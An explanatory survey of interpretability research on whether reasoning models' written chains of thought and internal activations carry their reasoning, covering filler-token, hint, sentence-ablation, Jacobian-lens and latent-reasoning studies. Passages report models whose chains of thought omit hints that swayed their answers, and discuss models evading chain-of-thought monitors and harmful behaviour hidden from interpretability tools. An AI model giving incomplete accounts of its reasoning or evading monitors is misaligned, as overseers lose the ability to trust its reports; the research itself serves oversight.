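Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A state account of these models can quote the chain of thought instead of using probes, but only if the answer depends on the sentences and on what they mean. The imaginary Blockhead machine prints reasoning that plays no part in its answer. A real model might sometimes do the same, or it might use its sentences in a way that readers don't expect.

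### Three hypotheses about what carries the reasoning

When a model writes out its steps, three things change at once. There is now a text with a meaning, the activations go through a longer sequence, and the model does more computation. Wang turns each of these into a hypothesis about what mainly carries multi-step reasoning:

| Hypothesis | What carries the reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
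| H2 | The written text | Changing the meaning of a step has the strongest effect on the answer, and the model settles on an answer only as the text gets there |
| H1 | The latent trajectory | Changing the right activations affects the answer even if the text is missing or misleading, and the activations often indicate the answer before the text does |
| H0 | Extra serial computation of any kind | Other ways of spending the same amount of computation help about as much |

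Suppose a model has written "Dallas is in Texas" and is about to name the state's capital. If the text carries the reasoning, changing the written "Texas" to "California" should make the model answer "Sacramento". If the latent trajectory carries it, this edit should affect the answer less than replacing the part of the activations that represents Texas. If only the amount of computation counts, a string of meaningless words should help as much as the sentence.

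Most experiments can't separate these hypotheses, because asking a model to write out its steps changes the text, the activations and the computation together. Wang therefore proposes a design with six conditions:

- a baseline
- a change to the meaning of the written steps
- a control text of matching cost, without the relevant content
- a targeted change to the activations
- a sham change to the activations, also of matching cost
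- extra computation without any targeted change

If changing the meaning of the written reasoning has an effect that the control text lacks, this supports H2. If a targeted change to the activations has a larger effect than a sham change, this supports H1. If extra computation alone recovers most of the gains, H0 is the better explanation. Researchers should also measure when the model settles on its answer, since accuracy alone may not distinguish H1 from H2.

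### Wang's experiments

Wang compared families of methods on three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One family had the models write out steps in various formats, another steered their activations, and the last spent computation on sampling, voting and search. To match the budgets, Wang gave each run a cost

B = Σ α_i N_i

where N_i is the number of operations of one kind, such as generated tokens, changes to activations or calls to a verifier, and α_i is the cost of one such operation. The best method from each family then competed at equal cost. Some of the problems came from templates and others from standard tests:

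| Problems | What they require | Best family | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | No written steps | Activations | 2.4 |
| Templates | Written steps that a program checks | Text | 2.1 |
| Templates | Search | Computation | 3.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K-Platinum) | No written steps | Activations | 1.9 |
| Questions about several documents (HotpotQA) | A written retrieval plan | Text | 2.3 |
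| Competition maths (MATH) | Search and verification | Computation | 3.4 |

The same family won for all three models. On two mixed sets of problems, one of them a coding test, no family won clearly.

Wang also looked for particular activations that carry the reasoning. In school maths, disabling them lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham change did, and transplanting the right ones into a failed run raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than a random transplant did. Keeping these activations while corrupting the text left accuracy 4.9 points higher than keeping the text while disabling the activations. On the document questions, where the written plan mattered, accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the text kept and the activations disabled.

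Wang concludes that researchers should study latent trajectories by default, but does not claim that reasoning happens in them on every task. The default would no longer be justified if well-matched experiments repeatedly found that targeted changes to the text have stronger effects than matched changes to activations, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains Wang credits to latent trajectories.

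The results are less decisive than the pattern suggests. They have no error bars, and the MATH set has 500 problems, so sampling error alone is about two points for one model's accuracy. The pattern also follows partly from how Wang set up the tasks. The "ordinary" version of the arithmetic templates leaves the carried digits latent, while another version requires the model to write them down and has a program check them. Activations matter more in the first version and text in the second, as one would expect from that setup. The experiments don't show how many real tasks resemble each version.

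### Memory that doesn't explain

Even when the answer depends on the text, the text may not describe the computation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in abbreviations, and leave out most of the calculations they did in their head. Somebody else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

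A language model is in a similar position. If S_k is the text after k cycles and M is the model, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ adds the new token to the end of the text. Levy and colleagues conclude that the tokens are the only state that carries over from one cycle to the next.

Programs that run language models also store a KV (key-value) cache. It contains vectors that the attention heads computed at earlier positions, so that the program doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. If someone deleted the cache halfway through a chain of thought, the model could recompute the same vectors from the tokens so far. The cache therefore adds no information to the text, though it can hold results that no reader would find there. If the model works out Texas at the position of "Dallas", later positions can get Texas from the cache even if the word never appears.

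A written token also does two things that the cache can't. It records which token the program picked at random from the model's probabilities, and it goes back in at the first layer, so it can influence every layer. A vector cached at layer 20 can influence only layer 20 and above at later positions.

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how a text can be memory without being an explanation. This sequence, which comes up in counting problems, begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Imagine a program that reads the numbers written so far, adds the next one and forgets everything else. After 14, it can multiply the list by its own reverse and add up the products:

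1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the written numbers, but we can't tell from them how it got 42. Another program could use only the last number and its position, and calculate 14 × 18/6 = 42. Both programs write the same text, but we can tell them apart by changing it. If we replace the 5 with a 6, the first program writes 44 and the second still writes 42.

The written numbers need not mean what they seem to. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and these numbers would serve equally well as its memory. It could also work out two numbers in each cycle and write only the second.

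These examples prove that such texts are possible, but not that language models write them. Levy and colleagues suggest that models might use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from an enormous amount of ordinary language. Levy and colleagues also treat it as settled that the text is not a faithful explanation, but the experiments they cite support a weaker claim, that it is often unreliable.

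### Replacing the words with dots

Replacing the written reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, is one way to test whether the words matter. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this on commercial models in 2023 and found that the filler gave no benefit, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens, but only if their training includes worked solutions whose steps can run in parallel. When the training mixed filler with written solutions adapted to each problem, filler gave no improvement on the longer problems.

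Larger models turned out to benefit without special training. Brauer and colleagues put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The models could not write any reasoning, and saw only a few examples with filler in them. Accuracy rose on every type of task:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
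| Sum of two elements' atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two elements' atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of an Indian state's capital | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Each row gives one example of a type of question. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones, and filler before the question didn't help at all. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

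To find out what happens at the dots, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to activations from earlier layers to show which word they would produce. In sums of two facts, the first fact was easiest to read at the first few dots, the second at later dots, and the total only just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually still there but the total was missing.

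The researchers also tested whether the answer depends on these activations. They took 500 pairs of problems like the Mozart question, each pair with the same number to add but a different fact, and copied the cached vectors at the dots from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. So a dot can carry the information that Mozart died at 35, and the model can use it. This is consistent with the idea that the tokens determine the cache, since the question and the dots together determine it, but a reader couldn't learn the number from the dots.

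These results rule out the view that multi-step reasoning always needs meaningful text. They support H0 in part, because the extra positions help regardless of what is written there, and H1 in part, because the answer depends on the particular activations at those positions. They don't show that dots can replace a long chain of thought. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add layers for consecutive steps.

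The researchers also let DeepSeek V3 write out its solutions to the systems of equations. Each intermediate value then appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, whereas with filler dots the values had appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, but spread over many positions. On this task, at least, the written text seems to be a fairly good record of when the model reaches each result.

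### Answers that depend on an unmentioned hint

A chain of thought may also omit part of what led to the answer. In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did.

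Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models. The rate differed greatly between models (39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and depended more on training method and model family than on size. A keyword search found hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that models systematically suppress the information in their answers, but answers are also much shorter than chains of thought, and a keyword match doesn't show that the text admits to being influenced.

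The percentages depend on how researchers define a mention. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Even so, no plausible method would bring the lowest rates close to 100%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint suggests Austin, and the model writes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The hint may have made the model more likely to write these steps, and the steps may still have led to the answer. The text would be incomplete but not false, though it would omit the most important fact for someone who wants to know why the model changed its answer. Hint tests therefore show that readers can't rely on the text to list every cause, but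 they don't show that the written steps have no effect.

### Which sentences change the answer

Researchers can test the effect of a sentence more directly by letting the model continue many times with and without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions had 144 sentences on average. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that began with it and 100 from the point just before it, and kept those of the latter that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

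D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum is over all answers.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose that without a certain sentence, half of the continuations reach 19 and half reach 20, and that with it, 80% reach 19 and the rest reach 20. Then D is about 0.22.

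Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier point had higher scores than calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Both results make sense if calculations usually follow from a plan. The model needs the result of a calculation, but if we remove the sentence, it will probably redo the calculation. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea later in the text after researchers remove it. A useful step may therefore have a low score because the model restores it.

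In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object that D doesn't show the direction of the change. In our example, a sentence that reduced the share of correct answers from 50% to 20% would also score 0.22. They instead use the advantage, which is the probability of reaching a particular answer after a step minus the probability before it. The two sentences would then score 0.3 and −0.3.

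For a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, they estimated this from 50 continuations at each step and counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In their main test, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and that sentence had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

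Du and colleagues also used the measure to test the effect of hints, giving the model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asking whether the writer was in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, because the hinted answer was usually near certain from the start. In such cases the text seems to justify a decision more than it produces one, although the test covered only one small model and one kind of question.

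### Whether readers can identify the important steps

The two sentences about the geometry problem look equally important on the page. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can identify the consequential steps by reading the text. They scored how well each model ranked those steps above the rest, and estimated the highest score possible given the noise in their measurements. In responses with wrong answers, models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30, against an estimated maximum of about 0.6. In responses with right answers, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against an estimated maximum of 0.51 to 0.64. Models without this training did worse.

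People also do poorly on a related task, identifying which earlier sentence in a chain of thought affects a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for school maths problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the one whose removal would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target. They picked correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. They did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen3-32B (20.9%).

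The study shows that people can't predict how the text will continue after a deletion, but it provides less evidence that they misunderstand how the problem gets solved. In one question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most people would probably choose the earlier sentence that states this fact. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model starts its next sentence differently, though it might well have reached the same answer.

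Activations seem to be a better guide than the text to which steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) counted a step as important if the model needed it to get the right answer. They removed steps one at a time, starting with those ranked least important, as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts and the remaining text stayed plausible. When they ranked the steps by their influence inside the model, 18% to 31% were left. When the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked them from the text, 31% to 43% were left, which was worse than a random order for all five models on both sets of problems.

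They then trained probes to recognise important steps from the model's activations at each step. The probes were right at least 80% of the time and Gemini at most 60%, with guessing at 50%. The probes worked without access to later steps, so the activations already indicate a step's importance when the model writes the step.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which had training examples while Gemini had none. The training labels also came from the method that ranks steps by internal influence, though the paper checked other labels too. It concludes that activations contain more information about importance than tokens do. This can't be literally true, because the network computes its activations from the tokens. When a different model read the same text, probes on its activations did about as well. The information is therefore available to a network that reads the text, but people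 and models don't extract it when asked to judge which steps matter.

### Problems that need written steps

The written text could still be necessary. Du and colleagues found that the share of problems with a high chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61% when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the model wrote out its reasoning in every continuation they used to measure this chance. If it always writes the steps it needs and gets them right, its chance of success is 100% throughout and no step has any advantage, even if it would fail without writing. They acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero.

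The case that the written text is the reasoning is strongest when a task takes more consecutive steps than the model can do in one pass. Suppose a coin is under one of five cups, and the question lists 500 swaps between them. If that is too many for one pass, the model can write "After 20 swaps, the coin is under cup 3" and continue from there. That sentence is true or false, and the rest of the solution depends on it, so changing the 3 to a 4 should change the final answer accordingly. If it does, that is good evidence that the model uses the sentence in its ordinary sense and not as a private code. Dots couldn't record the coin's position, because they are the same whichever cup it is under.

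This matters for monitoring, where people or programs read a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour. According to Brauer and colleagues, Scott Emmons and others argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help on tasks that require a chain of thought. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that such monitoring had become less effective with GPT-6 Astra.

Developers can also force the answer to depend on the text. Young describes Faithful CoT, a 2023 method in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the model can't bypass the written steps. This works only for problems that can be written as programs, and the model still has to work out the translation in its activations.

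## Whether unwritten intermediate conclusions exist as states

When a model answers the Dallas question in a single word, its output doesn't show whether it used Texas as an intermediate step. To establish that it did, researchers have to find a representation of Texas in the activations and show that the answer depends on it. They have tested this on two-step questions since 2024. The evidence is now fairly good for single items such as Texas, but much weaker for anything like the complete statement that Dallas is in Texas.

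### From Stevie Wonder to Dallas

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the activation at the end of the song's title pointed to his name. The signal was usually stronger than when the prompt named a different song. They then changed the activation to strengthen the signal, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. This second effect was less reliable. For some types of question, the Llama 2 models seemed to use both steps in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence for the second step was only moderate. Larger models did better only on the first step.

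Biran, Gottesman and colleagues suggested a reason for this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They found that models often identify the bridge entity in early layers, at the end of its description, and take the second step in later layers, at the end of the question. If a model identifies the bridge entity too late, it may already have passed the layers that store the next fact. To test this, the researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so the model could process them again. In up to 66% of the cases a model got wrong, at least one copy led to the right answer. This count is generous because they tried many copies for each question, but the result fits the other evidence that depth limits how many steps a model can take in one pass.

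Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. Features for Dallas activated a group of features related to Texas. Together with features that promote naming a capital, these activated features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features they had recorded on other prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" with features for California, "Atlanta" with Georgia, "Beijing" with China, and "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire. For places that are not US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the replacement features more strongly, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

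The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas, so a memorised link and an intermediate step each partly explained the same run. The replacements show that the model can use whatever is in the Texas position, but not how much each path contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough replacement could override the direct link even if that link had mattered in the original run.

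### How the Jacobian lens reads an activation

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but the Jacobian lens gives a readable list of words for any activation. It estimates which words the activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues).

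To build the lens for a given layer, the researchers run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the model's own unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary:

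lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

A made-up example, which leaves out the rescaling, shows what the matrix adds. Suppose h = (1, 2), the unembedding vector for "spider" is (3, 0), and the one for "web" is (0, 1). The logit lens would score "spider" at 3 and "web" at 2. But suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers in h, so that J_ℓ h = (2, 1). The Jacobian lens would then score "spider" at 6 and "web" at 1. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the Jacobian lens corrects for the difference.

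The averaging filters out effects that an activation has in just one context. For example, a representation of a spider makes the word "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but its consistent effect across a thousand unrelated texts is to make the word "spider" more likely. This is also why the lens can detect a concept that the model is using but isn't about to output.

Each vocabulary entry has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variance. On a scale where the model's layers run from 0 to 100, the readings are mostly noise before about layer 38 and switch to the next word of the output from about layer 92. The researchers looked for unwritten reasoning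 in the layers in between.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts without changing anything else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

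The lens selects directions that make a model say "ant", but this doesn't guarantee that the model will use them to look up how many legs an ant has. Across 50 two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might contain a trace of the answer, 6, so that exchanging the animal also inserts the answer. To test this, the researchers compared exchanging the animals with exchanging the answers directly, at different layers. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

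They also wanted to know whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation. For this they made a probe for each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same entity. Only about 10–15% of a typical probe's variance lay in the J-space. In 90 two-step questions, they exchanged one entity for another using the J-space part of the probe, then using everything else:

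| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the information about the entity lay outside the J-space, but changing it there had little effect unless the change spread into the J-space. An ordinary probe could have found the entity easily without showing which part of the activation the model was using.

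The failures are harder to interpret. Even Sonnet and Opus didn't give the matching answer in about three cases out of ten. The model may have represented the entity in a way that no single word captures, or it may have had a direct path to the answer, as with Dallas and Austin.

In longer calculations, several intermediate results appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens readings at the last token of the prompt showed 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Further interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on the activations at these depths.

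The researchers also removed J-space contents wholesale. At every token, they deleted the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Accuracy on school maths fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that written steps can replace some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise keep in its activations.

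### Conclusions that the lens does not show

The model uses some information that does not appear in the J-space, so a researcher cannot produce a complete state account just by reading it. For example, when the model continues a passage with fixed line lengths, it has to track the number of characters to break each line in the right place. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and changing the directions for numbers had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked about the length of a line, numbers appeared. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the same exchange changed the answer from F to S.

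Sometimes a concept appears in the J-space but plays no part in the task. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was continuing the text or answering questions about it. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model answered that the language was French and that Victor Hugo was a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

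Gurnee and colleagues therefore distinguish flexible reasoning, which uses the J-space, from automatic processing, which bypasses it. The distinction fits their examples well, but they say they can't predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space. If the only sign that a task is automatic is that it doesn't use the J-space, the distinction explains little. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic through practice, and the lens might then miss it.

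### Words, concepts or whole propositions

The lens produces words, but the states it finds behave more like concepts. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". A tendency to say the English word couldn't by itself explain why the Chinese answer changed.

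A concept should also be usable in more than one kind of thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes four prompts about France. When the researchers used the same edit each time to replace France with China, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

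This argument is convincing for countries but doesn't extend to everything Gurnee and colleagues tested. They tried 192 exchanges with countries, months, animals and number words. Of these, 76 gave the matching answer, and 101 did at double strength. The exchange worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for number words at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

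A lens reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts fit together into a whole proposition. The researchers call this a limitation, and Chalmers raised the same problem about lists of active concepts. The model may well combine the concepts in a way the lens can't detect.

It might be enough that the model treats "spider" as the animal in question. The state would then function as the conclusion "the animal that spins webs is a spider", even though no single vector contains that sentence. This role would come partly from the state's position and how later layers use it. That would satisfy a theorist who requires only that states have content that can be true or false, but not one who also requires them to contain a subject and a predicate.

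Gurnee and colleagues also tried to read longer phrases from activations. Their "oracle lens" uses one trained model to propose phrases for an activation and another to turn each phrase into a vector. The first model learns to propose phrases whose vectors approximately add up to the activation. For a message from someone who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic". For code with a bug, they included "delete keys while iterating", which described the bug.

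These phrases are closer to propositions than single words are, but much of their grammar could come from the model that generates them. On average, they accounted for only 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations. The examples show only that a phrase describes an activation well. To show that the model represents the proposition, one would have to change who did what to whom while keeping the concepts the same, and find that the model's reasoning changed accordingly.

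### A comparison with conscious thought

The term "workspace" comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that they can all read. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they welcome the J-space as a testable example of such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experiences.

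The part of Dehaene and Naccache's commentary most relevant to sentence-like states is about the lens readings in the middle layers, where a few words score far above the rest. They call these activations "spiky" and say one would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They think human conscious thought relies on something like a language of thought, and they want researchers to explore the parallel further.

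That is more a suggestion than a finding, because the lens compares every activation with a list of separate words and could itself produce some of the discreteness. Even perfectly discrete states need not have a grammar that binds them to roles.

The commentary also identifies differences from the brain. The J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so it is not a separate group of units. Its capacity is closer to that of human working memory, which holds three or four items, than an initial count of about 25 active words suggested, because many of those words were related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops, whereas a transformer has none within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache think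 successive layers may partly make up for this, and that the model gains a loop of sorts when it reads its own output.

They also recall that a model's report of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. So if the J-space is what a model can report, it may be a good record of the model's intermediate conclusions but a poor guide to the process that produced them.

### Intermediate results that the output does not read

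Numbers gave mixed results in the J-space experiments, but they have an advantage for this kind of research, which is that we often know exactly which intermediate results to expect. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in a given base. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, where position 0 is the last digit. The answer is

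y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 10¹ = 10 gives 25.5, which rounds down to 25. Dividing 25 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, the tens digit. In base 16, the same number and position give 15.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of number and base that they had left out of training, the networks were right 99.83% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict each step of the formula from the activations, and compared them with predictions made directly from N, B and D:

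| Quantity | Value in the example | Best R² from activations | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 25.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The same, rounded down | 25 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 5 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The locations seemed right too. The power was easiest to read at the position of D in the first layer, the quotients at the same position two layers later, and the answer at the output in the last layer. With only these results, anyone would probably have concluded that the network follows the formula.

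The researchers then tested what the output positions receive from the position of D, first by blocking attention between these positions at selected layers. Blocking it from layer 4 onwards hardly affected accuracy, which stayed at 99.75%. Blocking it at just the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73%, and blocking it at every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. The early layers mattered most, although the quotients were easy to read in later layers too.

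A more specific test replaced what the output positions read from D with what they would have read in another prompt. Suppose the second prompt has N = 265 and the same base and digit position, so its rounded quotient is 26 and its answer is 6. If the output positions were reading the quotient, the network should now answer 6. But the network always kept its original answer when the two prompts differed only in N or only in B. When they differed only in D, it switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were reading which digit to report and did not use the quotient stored in the same place.

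Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that was enough to do the task. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still got 93.4% right. These connections carried N, B and D mostly separately to the output, where the networks combined them.

The intermediate quantities were partly readable even in untrained networks with random weights. A probe can therefore succeed because of how the architecture mixes its inputs, even if the network hasn't learned to compute the quantity. Training made the quantities easier to read, but the output positions still took other information from D.

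This finding counts against treating a successful probe as evidence of an intermediate conclusion, especially when the probe finds exactly the steps a person would have used. The networks might still compute a quotient at the output positions, whose computation the researchers didn't analyse. The finding also doesn't undermine the experiments with Texas and the spider, where changing the intermediate result did change the answer.

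### Thoughts that the model does not turn into words

The models discussed so far had to fit their unwritten reasoning into a single pass or write something down. When a model writes, it reduces an activation of thousands of numbers to one token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed this step. Their model, Coconut, feeds the last layer's activation back in as the next input, in place of a word's embedding. They call such an activation a continuous thought. After a few of these, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

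Training started with written solutions and replaced their steps with continuous thoughts, beginning with the first step and replacing more at each stage. It scored the model only on the remaining text, so the thoughts could contain whatever helped the model predict that text.

On ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require searching through a network of made-up categories, a small GPT-2 model scored 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written steps. On school maths, it scored 34.1% with continuous thoughts and 42.9% with written steps. The advantage of continuous thoughts therefore seems to depend on the task, and it was clearest on search.

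Hao and colleagues suspected that a continuous thought can represent several options at once. They made the model return to text early and measured the probabilities it assigned to the possible next categories. The probabilities were spread over several categories after one thought and were more concentrated after two. But an ordinary model can also assign similar probabilities to several next words without having followed any of them further.

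Zhu, Hao and colleagues showed how a vector could carry out such a search in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025). Take a network of one-way connections, and ask whether F or G can be reached from A:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → F, H → G

A model that writes one path at a time might go from A to B to D, find that it is stuck, and have to go back. In their construction, each thought is instead the sum of the vectors for all the places reached so far, scaled to length 1. If the vectors for different places are perpendicular and also have length 1, the search goes like this:

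| Thoughts so far | Places in the vector | Weight of each place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

The first layer stores each connection's start and end at one token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every connection that starts at a place it contains, and adds the places where those connections end. An MLP layer removes noise and makes the weights equal again. After three thoughts, the vector's dot product is 0.41 with F and 0 with G, so the model answers F.

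Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with no more thoughts than there are steps in the longest of the shortest routes between places in the network. In the best known general result for fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the number of written steps grows with the square of the number of places. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model and found similar mixtures in its thoughts, although they had not explicitly trained it to produce them. The model gave extra weight to places on the best route.

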